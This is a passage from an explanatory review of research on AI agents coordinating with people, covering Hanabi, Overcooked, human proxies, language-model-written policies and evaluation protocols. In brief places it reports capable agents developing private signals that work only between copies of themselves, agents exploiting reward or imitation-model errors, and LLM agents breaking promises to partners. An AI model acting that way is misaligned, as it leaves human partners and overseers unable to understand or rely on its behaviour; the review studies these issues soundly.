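Level 4 of off-belief learning does much better with the proxies, probably in part because its conventions overlap with people's. In the 2021 tests, level 4 scored 21.78 with an agent that signals playable cards by colour, as people often do, and 14.46 with one that signals them by rank. Level 6 is more consistent between runs than level 4, but scores almost 5 points lower with the proxies. The level 4 and level 6 agents also used different learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not be the cause.

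All four agents average less than 6 points with the convention program, although two copies of that program average 21.05. The agents would probably do better with human experts than these scores suggest, because a person might notice the misunderstandings and fall back on simpler hints, while the program always follows its rules. A few misread hints can also reduce a team's score to zero.

### When people already share a system

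A change to the game with A, B and C shows why these methods can succeed in one setting and fail in another. Suppose people pick A 80 per cent of the time, and B and C 10 per cent each, because everyone they know does the same. The rewards have not changed, so Other-Play still selects C, which now earns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with a person. A best response to people picks A and earns 0.80. Ordinary self-play averages 0.45, earning 0.80 in runs that end on A and 0.10 in runs that end on B.

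Removing arbitrary conventions is therefore useful when people have no shared convention either, or when theirs follows from the structure of the task. If people have already settled on an arbitrary convention, this method stops the agent from learning it, whereas ordinary self-play might find it by luck. The Hanabi results fit this account. With the human proxies, the margin of error is 1.54 points for ordinary self-play and 0.09 for high-entropy training, which suggests that some self-play runs came much closer to human conventions than others.

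The tests with people follow a similar pattern. The people in the Overcooked studies did not know their partners and had no agreed system for sharing a kitchen, so an agent could do well by keeping out of the way and doing the jobs left undone. The board game club members were not Hanabi experts, and they did better with Other-Play than with self-play. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 study, experienced players rated Other-Play poorly, but novices did not.

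Training with varied partners only partly solves this problem. An agent can learn to respond to a convention only if something like it appears in the training pool, and separate self-play runs are unlikely to produce the finesse. The methods also struggle when partners need to signal to each other, even if no human conventions are involved. Across six kitchens in OvercookedV2, where the cooks may have to communicate the recipe, the best average cross-play score was 62 for Other-Play and 46 for Fictitious Co-Play. Ordinary self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with their own training partners. Chirra and colleagues took the cross-play figures from earlier tests.

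*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents prevented from making arbitrary choices still need some way to agree. If two players have to pick the same one of five equivalent cards, Other-Play stops them from always picking green but gives them no other way to coordinate. The paper's method shows each agent which objects its partner is attending to, so the pair can settle on a card during the game. The method improved cross-play scores in three games, but it was tested only with other agents.

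Players can coordinate by looking at the same card because they can make a new agreement each time. People already follow a convention such as driving on the left before the agent arrives, so the agent has to learn it from their behaviour or be told the rule.

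## Can language models supply the conventions people use?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. This is behavioural cloning applied to writing. Some of the text, such as traffic rules and guides to Hanabi, describes how people coordinate. A language model can therefore provide a human convention without records of play, either by recalling it or by following a written description.

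In Hanabi, the best recent models can turn a written guide into programs that score about 20 points with a partner that follows the guide, while agents trained without human data or a guide score less than 6. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests with other programs. A small test with people suggests that language has another advantage, because someone can explain the agent's convention to its partner.

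### A language model as the anchor

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces InstructRL. A person writes an instruction that describes a convention, and a language model scores how well each possible action fits it. These scores form the anchor policy, in place of a clone of human players. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the anchor.

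The first test of the method was a game with five balls. Some balls add 1 point to the score and the rest subtract 1 point, but only Alice can see which. She calls out a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks up a ball, it goes back on the table and subtracts 1 point each time he picks it up again. Many codes earn the maximum score, and ordinary reinforcement learning found arbitrary ones. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs found the code a person would expect, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names and ends the game when she repeats a number. The language model could not work out when Bob should end the game, so he learned that from the reward.

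For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction to play cards after a colour hint and another to play them after a rank hint. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, yes-or-no questions such as whether to play a certain card after a certain hint. They gave the model only the partner's last move, so the agent had to learn the rest of the game from reward. The agents came to rely on the kind of hint in their instruction and scored almost as well as an agent trained without one, averaging 23.78 and 23.92 in self-play compared with 23.96.

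Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions, in random order:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction not shown to the person | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

Each person played with one of the two instructed agents without seeing its instruction, and with the other after reading its instruction. Explaining the convention added about 11 points without any change to the agents, so mismatched conventions were probably the main reason for the low scores. But when people did not know the instruction, the instructed agents did no better than the ordinary one, so the language model had not given them a convention that people would guess. The benefit came from having a convention that could be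 explained in a few sentences. With only ten games per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Policies written as programs

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues instead had much stronger language models write the whole policy as a computer program. They call their system a coding agent, meaning a language model connected to tools for editing files and running code.

The coding agent receives the rules of the game, a list of what each player can see and do, and a template for the program. It has no access to the internet or the game's source code. The program is meant to score well with partners that other coding agents have written independently, but the agent can test it only with a copy of the same program. It has up to two hours to test and revise the program, then submits the version it judges most likely to work with unfamiliar partners. The finished program plays without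 further help from the language model.

To measure cross-play, Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times, with a fresh start and differently worded instructions each time. They then paired the resulting programs and had each pair play 1,024 games.

The six kitchens in OvercookedV2 test three ways of communicating a recipe that only one cook can see. In the "demo" kitchens, the informed cook can start the dish and let the other continue it. In the "grounded" kitchens, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the "test-time" kitchens, the cooks must work out a signal during the game, using the points from each delivery to check whether they have understood each other. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

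| Kitchen | Astra, self-play | Astra, cross-play | Fable, self-play | Fable, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

No earlier method in the comparison scored above 112 in cross-play in any of these kitchens, or above 23 in the two test-time kitchens.

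The code shows how the programs can form a convention during the game instead of needing to know one in advance. In one of Astra's programs, the informed cook puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient its partner adds to the pot. It reuses signals that led to the right dish and tries another if nothing happens. One of Fable's programs interprets its partner's signals instead. It considers 17 possible explanations for where its partner stands and which way it faces, and updates their probabilities after deliveries.

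In some runs, Fable also went beyond playing with copies. In one, it wrote several alternative partners and found that some of them misread its signal for one recipe. It then changed the program to switch signals when the other cook did nothing or used the wrong ingredient. Fictitious Co-Play also relies on varied partners, but the researchers supply them.

In the cooperative game Yokai, players inspect and move face-down cards and give hints, aiming to group the cards by colour. In a nine-card version with imperfect memory, Fable's programs averaged 6.9 in cross-play and Astra's averaged 6.5. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games, but no one played with the programs. In a 16-card version, both models averaged 8.0, while the earlier method tested could not score even with its own training partner.

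These results depend on very capable models. Chirra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programs written by an older generation of models coordinated poorly even in simple games. In their own tests, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged only 8 and 4 in cross-play in the test-time kitchens. Feedback also helped, as revised programs scored higher in cross-play than first attempts in all 30 comparisons. But when Astra had to write its program in a single reply, without running any code, the program still beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten environments, so much of the ability was present before any feedback.

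### Hanabi with and without a guide

Chirra and colleagues had a coding agent write one set of Hanabi programs from the rules alone, and another from the rules plus the guide to the basic level of the H-group conventions, with worked examples. They tested both sets with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows those conventions, and with the human proxies trained on recorded games.

| Model | With the convention program: no guide | With the convention program: guide | With human proxies: no guide | With human proxies: guide |
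|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 | 15.53 | 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 | 18.60 | 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 | 17.02 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 | 19.34 | 18.17 |

With the guide, Fable's programs scored within a point of 21.05, the average for two copies of the convention program playing together. The guide also helped in larger games. Astra's programs averaged 22.72 with the convention program in three-player games and 20.91 in five-player games.

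Fable's score of 14.87 without the guide is also far above the scores of agents trained without human data, likely in part because the model had already learned the conventions. Four models tested on the basic H-group rules earned between 83 and 89 per cent of the available points from memory. Programs that give clear, literal hints might also do fairly well with this partner, so recall may not explain the whole score.

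The guide made little difference with the human proxies. Scores rose by up to 1.4 points with two models and fell by up to 1.2 with the other two. The proxies learned from many players, who probably did not all follow the basic guide. A written convention helps most when the partner follows it too.

Weaker models could not use the guide well. Luna's self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 with the guide, probably because its programs misapplied the conventions. Even strong models recalled the rules better than they applied them, scoring 42 to 75 per cent on worked examples.

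Written rules are especially useful for rare conventions, because a language model can learn one from a short explanation, while a clone has to learn it from a few scattered examples. Chirra and colleagues counted how often programs completed a finesse in three-player games when one was available, which was on about 0.4 per cent of turns. Astra's programs completed none without the guide and 32 per cent with it, compared with 48 per cent for the convention program.

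### Combining the program with reward

The programs written with the guide averaged between 18.6 and 21.8 in self-play, while agents trained by reinforcement learning exceed 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect the programs score lower because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long series of moves implies. A neural network can learn to do this over billions of steps of self-play, but it can't make use of a written guide.

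Their hybrid method trains a network by self-play and also rewards it for choosing the same actions as the program. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

L(π) = L_SP(π) + λ·E[ −log π(a_code | history) ]

L_SP is the usual self-play objective, written so that a lower value means a higher score, and a_code is the action the program would take. The second term is the behavioural cloning penalty applied to the program's actions, and Chirra and colleagues set λ to 0.2. Because the program picks a single action in each situation, this term equals KL(τ‖π) with the program as the anchor τ. The program can supply an action in any situation the network reaches, so the penalty does not need recorded play from that situation.

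The hybrid improved on Astra's programs with every kind of partner:

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With human proxies | With the convention program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's programs, with the guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid trained with them | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid scores about 22 with both kinds of human-like partner, the highest results in the comparison. It scores higher with the convention program than two copies of that program do together. The same reinforcement learning method scores far lower with both partners when it trains without the program, so the program and the reward both contribute.

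### How much did the models already know?

A model may score well on a benchmark because it remembers a published solution from its training data. Chirra and colleagues checked for this by asking the models about OvercookedV2. Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe the coordination problem in them, yet its programs outperformed every earlier method. The Claude models named all six, but no model could draw any of the layouts exactly.

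The researchers also designed two new kitchens. Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play there, and Fable's averaged 64 and 75. Ordinary self-play agents scored 90 and 80 with their own partners but only 31 and 36 in cross-play. Because the kitchens were new, memorised solutions cannot explain the programs' success.

The programs may still agree with one another because they come from models with similar training. Programs written by different models also worked well together, and of these pairings, Astra's and Fable's did best. But both models learned from large amounts of human writing, so they are not as independent as two strangers from different communities. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may have helped, but they could not measure how much.

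Knowing human conventions helps a program work with people, and the method is meant to use that knowledge. It is unclear how well this would carry over to unwritten conventions, such as the habits of a particular team. The programs' ability to form signals during a game might help, but the study paired them only with other programs. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

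### The effect of the objective

In one experiment, Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the same tools and time in the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, but asked some to maximise the self-play score and others to maximise the score with independently written partners. Both groups could test their programs only in self-play.

When the goal was self-play, more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When the goal was cross-play, more capable models wrote programs with higher cross-play scores. **The objective determined whether greater capability widened the gap or improved coordination.**

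A more capable model is better both at finding private signals that work between copies of itself and at avoiding them when it has a reason to.

The final program was also selected differently in the two groups. With the self-play goal, the researchers took the program with the highest self-play score, while with the cross-play goal, the model chose. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the selection rule. Developers who select agents by self-play score could get worse partners as their models improve.

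### Language models working alone and in pairs

Language models can also act as agents directly, exchanging messages while they work. Several studies compare one agent that does a whole task with two agents that share it. This differs from comparing self-play with cross-play, because the single agent has no partner.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half of the squares hidden and had to agree on every move. Most models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, even when they received the information as two incomplete maps. Nearly all did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

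Even copies of the same model can follow different conventions. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column, while the other read them as column then row. Stronger models often avoided this by stating their coordinate system in the first message. When a stronger model handled the first few messages before a weaker one took over, much of the loss in performance disappeared.

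*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in programming. Two agents in separate workspaces each added a feature to the same software and could message each other. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

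Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not significantly raise their success rate. Two agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures and attributed 42 per cent to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing. Another 32 per cent came from broken promises, and 26 per cent from poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

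The loss seems to shrink as models improve. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles, again with the information split between two agents. The weakest models lost about half of their success when they worked in pairs, and more capable models lost less. Sun and colleagues then told the agents to rely only on stated facts, ask for missing information, combine both views and check the answer. This recovered about 38 per cent of the loss (±14 points), so part of the problem was how the agents communicated.

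This is consistent with the finding that stronger models can have a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Sun and colleagues did not train the pairs or select them for scoring well with copies of themselves, so nothing in their setup would favour private signals.

None of these three studies included people. Khatua and colleagues expect that agents need the same abilities to work with people as with each other, but their experiment did not test this. A person may notice a misunderstanding that two copies of a model would miss, or may leave more unsaid than another model would.

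### Training assistants for the whole conversation

Training can also improve how language models work with others. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the planner in a team of coding agents, and the team's measured gain from collaboration rose during training with all three models tested. This measure covers only the planner's own team, so it resembles a self-play score and does not show how the planner would work with an unfamiliar partner or a person.

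Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant for people and then tested it with them. Developers usually train assistants to give replies that people rate highly one at a time. This favours an immediate answer, even when a question would save the user work later. Wu and colleagues instead rewarded each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation:

Reward for a reply = E[ R(whole conversation) ]

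The average covers simulated continuations of the conversation. R adds the success of the task to a rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, was told to act like a person and played the user. In the terms used for games, the assistant learned a best response to a human proxy, though this proxy was not built from records of the task.

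An assistant may learn to exploit quirks in any such proxy, so it is important to test it with people. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Users of the trained assistant were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time than users of the original model. Users of the third assistant, which had only been told to ask more questions, took longer than either group and complained that it repeated its questions.

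The trained assistant also asked some unnecessary questions. In a separate test without people, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but it gave a direct answer to only 72 per cent of the clear ones, down from 90 per cent. One participant in the writing study complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given". The participants rated their own documents, so the study shows that they preferred working with the assistant, but not that other readers would prefer the results.

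## How should coordination with people be measured?

The most direct way to find out whether people can work with an agent is to have them try. This is slow and expensive, so researchers usually start with cheaper tests. These help find weaknesses early, but a good result does not show that people could work with the agent. Human proxies are the closest substitute for people. The best-known proxies, built for Hanabi, predict human moves well, but their designers had not tested them in games with people.

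### Self-play and cross-play scores

Training already produces the self-play score, so reporting it takes almost no extra work. A high score shows that the agent can do the task with a partner that shares all its habits. A low score can understate how well the agent plays with other partners. The three-player Hanabi clone played badly with copies of itself but much better with two human proxies.

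Cross-play between training runs requires researchers to train the agent several times, but it reveals private conventions that the self-play score does not. In one game that Kang and colleagues used, four agents start in the same square and must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 990 points with their training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with state blocking averaged 982 and 957, respectively.

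The gap between self-play and cross-play scores, which some papers emphasise, is also small for an agent that plays badly with everyone. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, one method that trains with a varied population scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. State blocking had a larger gap, scoring 193 and 160, but was a much better partner.

The usual cross-play test changes only the random seed, but code written independently by two laboratories would differ in many other details. Wolski and colleagues tested whether these differences matter for Other-Play in the card game Yokai. They made 22 implementations that varied in network type, depth, learning-rate schedule, discount factor and other settings, and trained each one eight times. They discarded the 11 implementations with an average self-play score below 5.

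Agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 when paired with one another (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). The similar scores support the usual test, which changes only the seed, for competent implementations of Other-Play in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues did not test other games, coordination methods or learning algorithms. One team also wrote all the implementations, so they may differ less than implementations from separate laboratories would.

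To calculate the margin of error, Wolski and colleagues used each run only once per comparison. Researchers usually pair every run with every other, but then the results are not independent, because the same run appears in many pairings. Wolski and colleagues also warn against training too few runs, since three of the eight runs of one implementation were noticeably weaker than the rest.

A high cross-play score does not show whether people use the same conventions as the agents. High-entropy Hanabi agents averaged more than 24 points with each other but less than 12 with human proxies.

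### Partners trained in other ways

The next step is to pair the agent with a held-out population, meaning partners that were produced by other training methods and that the agent never trained with. A good result shows that the agent does not depend on its partner having learned the same way. Chirra and colleagues object that even a varied set of such partners may not resemble the ones an agent will encounter in practice.

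Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, tried to make the set of partners more representative. They gave each partner extra rewards or penalties for particular events in the game, so that it developed its own preferences. They then selected partners whose best responses differed as much as possible, since two partners can behave differently and still have the same best response. Finally, they added earlier, weaker versions of the selected partners.

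Their measure divides the agent's score by the score of a best response:

Proximity to best response = J(agent, partner) / J(BR(partner), partner)

Dividing an agent's score by the best score possible with the same partner avoids penalising the agent for a weak partner. In the earlier game where people pick C 80 per cent of the time, the best response earns 0.72 with a person. The imitator earns 0.60, or 83 per cent of that, and the self-play agent earns 0.10, or 14 per cent.

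Wang and colleagues had people play Overcooked with agents from five training methods, and ranked the methods by score. They then measured how closely this ranking correlated with the rankings produced using other test partners, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Test partners | Match with the human ranking, Coordination Ring | Match with the human ranking, Counter Circuit |
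|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' generated partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Ordinary self-play came last with every type of partner, including people, which raises all the correlations. When it is excluded, the correlations for Counter Circuit fall to 0.2 for human proxies and −0.8 for self-play agents. With so few methods, swapping two in the ranking changes the correlation a lot, so this is weak evidence about which test is best. But it shows that testing with human proxies can rank methods in the wrong order. Counter Circuit was also one of the kitchens where the 2019 clones played much worse than people.

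Results also depend on the task and the partner's skill. Wang and colleagues found little difference between the methods on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Agents fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones, so a test with only weak partners would miss a common problem.

### Replayed human behaviour

In a replay test, the partner repeats what a person did in a recording. The behaviour is real, and the test is easy to run once the recordings exist. In driving, a good result shows that the agent can fit in with the paths people drove over a few seconds. But a replayed driver never reacts to the agent, so the agent may only have learned to keep out of the way.

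Replay works less well in turn-based games. If a Hanabi agent makes a different move from the recorded player, the partner's next recorded hint may be about a card that is no longer in the agent's hand. Researchers can still ask what the agent would do at each point in a recorded game, but this measures agreement with people's moves rather than how well the game would have gone.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

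A human proxy can react to the agent. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues created a public Hanabi test with four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They started with clones trained on 147,621 games from hanab.live. All the games follow the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players combine in different ways.

The clones then trained in self-play for 5 billion steps, with a penalty for departing from their original policies. This raised the two-player self-play scores by 3 to 4 points, to 22.55 and 22.97. The three-player scores rose by 14 to 16 points, to 20.88 and 21.21. Scores of 0 fell to at most 0.34 per cent of games for every proxy.

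Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the games private so developers cannot tune their agents to them. They released 3,079 games for training. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The results appear on a public leaderboard.

**Checks on the proxies.** The researchers tested in several ways whether the proxies had stayed human-like during self-play:

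- They paired the proxies with the original clones. The clones scored much higher with the proxies than with copies of themselves.
- They compared the proxies' choices with moves in human games that neither the clones nor the proxies had trained on. In two-player games, a proxy's most probable move matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the clones. In three-player games the figures were 44 and 51 per cent.
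- They measured two habits. When a hint was possible, people gave one 47 per cent of the time in two-player games, and the proxies did so 45 and 48 per cent of the time. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- They read through one game move by move. The proxies followed the H-group conventions in 88 per cent of moves, and most of their errors came from confusing one convention with another.

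The comparison with unseen human games is the strongest of these checks. The clones and proxies learned from the same data, so they could make the same mistakes. The two habits are measured as averages, so a proxy could give hints as often as people do but use them to signal different things.

The choice of λ matters because self-play without a penalty moves an agent away from human conventions, as the earlier experiment with eight values of λ showed. Agents trained with stronger penalties coordinated well with each other, while the agent trained without a penalty did worse with partners trained at higher λ. The two-player proxies use 0.2 and 0.3. At those values, the agents in the experiment predicted human moves well and rarely or never scored 0. The three-player proxies use 0.1 and 0.15, but the experiment did not cover three-player games.

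### Results of the challenge

The table gives the first leaderboard. Prediction loss comes from a separate, optional task in which the agent receives the history of an unseen human game and gives a probability for each possible next move. Its loss is the average of −log(probability of the move the person made), so lower is better.

| Agent | Two players: mean score (median) | Two players: prediction loss | Three players: mean score (median) | Three players: prediction loss |
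|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | 1.33 | not tested | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 (20) | 10.82 | 11.89 (12) | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 (16) | 3.52 | 11.55 (6) | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 7.81 | 12.87 (18) | 6.40 |
| Regularised self-play | 12.76 (15) | 0.96 | 14.03 (16) | 0.80 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 12.60 | 6.34 (0) | 8.60 |
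| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 (0) | – | 14.62 (18) | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, not given them | 5.43 (0) | – | 14.38 (18) | – |
| Clone | 2.12 (0) | 0.86 | 3.31 (0) | 0.70 |
| *For reference:* the proxies themselves | 22.76 (23) | 0.54 | 20.86 (21) | 0.62 |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone of all the games | 22.59 (23) | 5.00 | 18.80 (19) | 7.53 |

The agents above the reference rows used only the released games or no human data. Off-belief learning did best with two players without using any human games, so none of the tested methods that learned from the small dataset beat it. The best response to a clone scored about 3 points higher when the clone had learned from the full collection.

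A large gap between the mean and median suggests that many games ended with a score of 0. Other-Play often played well with the proxies, with a median score of 19, but failures lowered its mean to 13.91.

The order of the weaker agents is less certain. Dizdarević and colleagues trained ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play only once each, although results can vary widely between runs. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games, and much stronger models are now available. The hybrid agents that Chirra and colleagues trained in 2026 averaged about 21 to 22 points with two-player bots from the challenge. In that study, the bots averaged 23.80 with each other, higher than in the original paper, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

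### Predicting people and playing with them

On the leaderboard, prediction loss was a poor guide to how well an agent coordinated with its partners. The clone had the lowest prediction loss of the agents trained on the released games and was the worst partner. The best response to a clone of all the games scored almost as well as the proxies, but its prediction loss in two-player games was more than nine times theirs.

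The game with choices A, B and C shows why. An agent that always picks C is the best partner for people who pick C 80 per cent of the time, but its prediction loss is infinite because it gives A and B no probability. The imitator gives each choice its true frequency and has the lowest possible loss, 0.64, but earns less reward. A good partner has to take people's choices into account, but it does not have to copy them.

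Prediction is therefore a useful test for a human proxy but a poor one for an agent meant to work with people. A more relevant test would be whether the agent can predict its *partner's* next move. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this in Overcooked by having the agent predict the next state of the kitchen, from which the researchers infer the partner's action. However, an agent could predict a person's action correctly and still respond badly.

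### Do the proxies favour certain agents?

The Hanabi proxies learned by cloning followed by regularised self-play, so they might work best with agents made in the same way. The leaderboard shows no sign of a large bias. Regularised self-play on the released games averaged 12.76 with two players, more than 8 points below off-belief learning. But its clone learned from few games, so a bias might appear only with more data. The best response to a clone of the full collection did very well, but it learned from the same data as the proxies, so its score could reflect either human conventions or quirks that the clones share.

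Researchers can look for such a bias by adding a partner built differently. Chirra and colleagues used the hand-written convention program. Their hybrid agents, which trained by self-play with an imitation term, scored slightly higher with the program than with the proxies. A shared training method cannot explain their success with a hand-written program.

Other results are less reassuring. Off-belief learning at level 4 and the programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without a guide did almost equally well with the proxies, averaging 19.70 and 19.34, but they averaged 5.19 and 14.87 with the convention program. The proxies and the program cannot both accurately predict scores with the same group of players. The program may be stricter than people because it never departs from its rules, and the proxies may be more forgiving, but only games with people could settle this.

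The proxies may also lack rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* that a clone trained on a small set of games lost the finesse convention. The challenge's proxies learned from far more games, so they are less likely to have lost it.

The published checks would probably not reveal whether the proxies lack the finesse, because such plays are too rare to affect overall averages. Dizdarević and colleagues could find out by measuring the convention gap for finesse-like plays in games between the proxies. If the proxies do lack it, an agent that uses the finesse as experts do would lose points.

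### Sessions with people

People remember earlier games, get tired, notice patterns and change their behaviour. A good result in tests with people reflects all of these effects, but it applies only to people similar to the participants and with a similar amount of practice.

The way a session is designed affects what its results mean. *CooT* (2025) describes an Overcooked study in which 36 people played eight short episodes with each of four agents in random order. Only colours distinguished the agents, so participants could not tell which method they were judging. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), each of 40 participants played six rounds with different agents, drawn at random from five training runs. A study that uses only one run of each method may be comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one.

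A team's score may not show what each partner contributed. In an Overcooked study reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human-AI teams' scores stayed about the same across episodes, but people delivered a growing share of the dishes. The agent could do most of the work alone, so the score did not show that people were changing how they worked with it. Pairs of people, who had to develop a strategy together, improved over time. Testing the agent with a partner who does nothing would show how much of the score depends on cooperation.

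Studies need to ask people about their preferences separately from measuring scores. In Wang and colleagues' Overcooked study, participants' rankings of the agents broadly matched the scores, but in the larger Hanabi study, scores explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Kang and colleagues recorded both the number of collisions per delivery and how smoothly participants felt the collaboration went. Such measures can show that one agent is better to work with than another with the same score.

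Many studies are too small to detect modest differences. In the 2022 Hanabi experiment with 56 people, piKL3's average score had a standard error of 1.28, which implies a standard deviation of about 9.6 points for single games. With this much variation, a study would need about 360 games per agent, each with a different person, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents. Having the same people play both agents could reduce that number if good players score well with both.

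### A short protocol

A team that wants to test an agent for work with people could follow these steps:

1. Decide who the agent's future partners are, which conventions they use and how much experience they have. Register the main comparison and the number of participants before testing.
2. Train each method at least eight times. Report both the self-play and the cross-play score, and use each run only once when calculating the margin of error.
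3. Test the agents with weak, average and expert partners from other training methods, and with a partner who does nothing. Divide each score by that of a best response where possible.
4. Test them with a human proxy and with a partner built in a different way, such as a rule-based program. Check the proxy on unseen human games, looking separately at rare conventions.
5. Recruit people from the intended group. Hide which agent is which, randomise the order, and draw the agents from several training runs. Include a best response to a human clone and, if possible, pairs of people for comparison.
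6. Record the score, each partner's share of the work, visible mistakes and which agent people would choose to work with again. Report first games separately from later ones, since people learn.

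## What if human conventions are poor, or people adapt to the agent?

Keeping an agent close to recorded human play makes sense if people have good conventions and will go on using them. But some conventions are inefficient or harmful, and people change their behaviour to suit a new partner. In simulation, agents that test whether a partner can switch to a better convention get more reward with partners who can, and usually slightly less with those who can't.

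An agent may also have to work out what its partner wants. In a Minecraft study, people found an assistant trained to infer their goal more helpful than one that imitated a human assistant. Keeping an agent close to an imitation model is an unreliable safeguard against a faulty reward, because a strong agent can exploit the model's uncertainty about what people would do.

### What the penalty preserves

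Between actions that earn the same reward, a KL penalty keeps the human odds, whether or not the human choice is a good one.

In the game with choices A, B and C, people mostly pick C, although matching on A gives a reward of 1.0 and matching on C only 0.9. Suppose the person would willingly switch to A. With λ = 0.2, always matching on A is worth 1.0 − 0.46 = 0.54 after the penalty, and always matching on C is worth about 0.86. The reward for matching on A would have to exceed 1.32 before the agent preferred it. The penalty applies in every round, even long after the partner has switched to A.

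*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the general dilemma. Staying close to a poor anchor policy limits how well the agent can do, but loosening the penalty for departing from it lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that learn to reason from automatically checked answers. Under its assumptions, loosening any limit on how far the model's reasoning may drift from human language would permit a higher reward.

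A convention can also suit the players and harm someone else. If drivers in the recordings routinely speed past a school, a clone learns to speed as well. A reward for arriving without a collision does not correct the habit, so the developer has to add a penalty for speeding. If 99 drivers in 100 speed, driving slowly must earn λ·log 99, or 4.6λ, more than speeding for the agent to do each equally often. The developer can avoid this calculation by forbidding speeding outright.

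### Whose conventions does the agent learn?

Suppose 90 per cent of the people in the data pass each other on the left and 10 per cent on the right, and a successful pass earns 1 point. A clone passes on the right 10 per cent of the time. A regularised agent that cannot tell the two groups apart earns an average of 0.9 points for going left and 0.1 for going right. With λ = 0.2, it goes right only 0.2 per cent of the time, so it coordinates with the minority even less often than the clone does. If it could recognise a partner from the minority, it would go right 94 per cent of the time.

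Developers can change the mix of training partners. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) groups trained programs by the partners they score well with, then gives every group equal weight in training. In a matching game where some conventions were rare among the training partners, this raised the score by up to 40 per cent. The test partners were spread evenly over the conventions, which favours equal weighting. If 90 per cent of real partners follow one convention, equal weighting may lower the average score, so the developer has to decide how much the minority's results should count.

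### When is a departure worth its cost?

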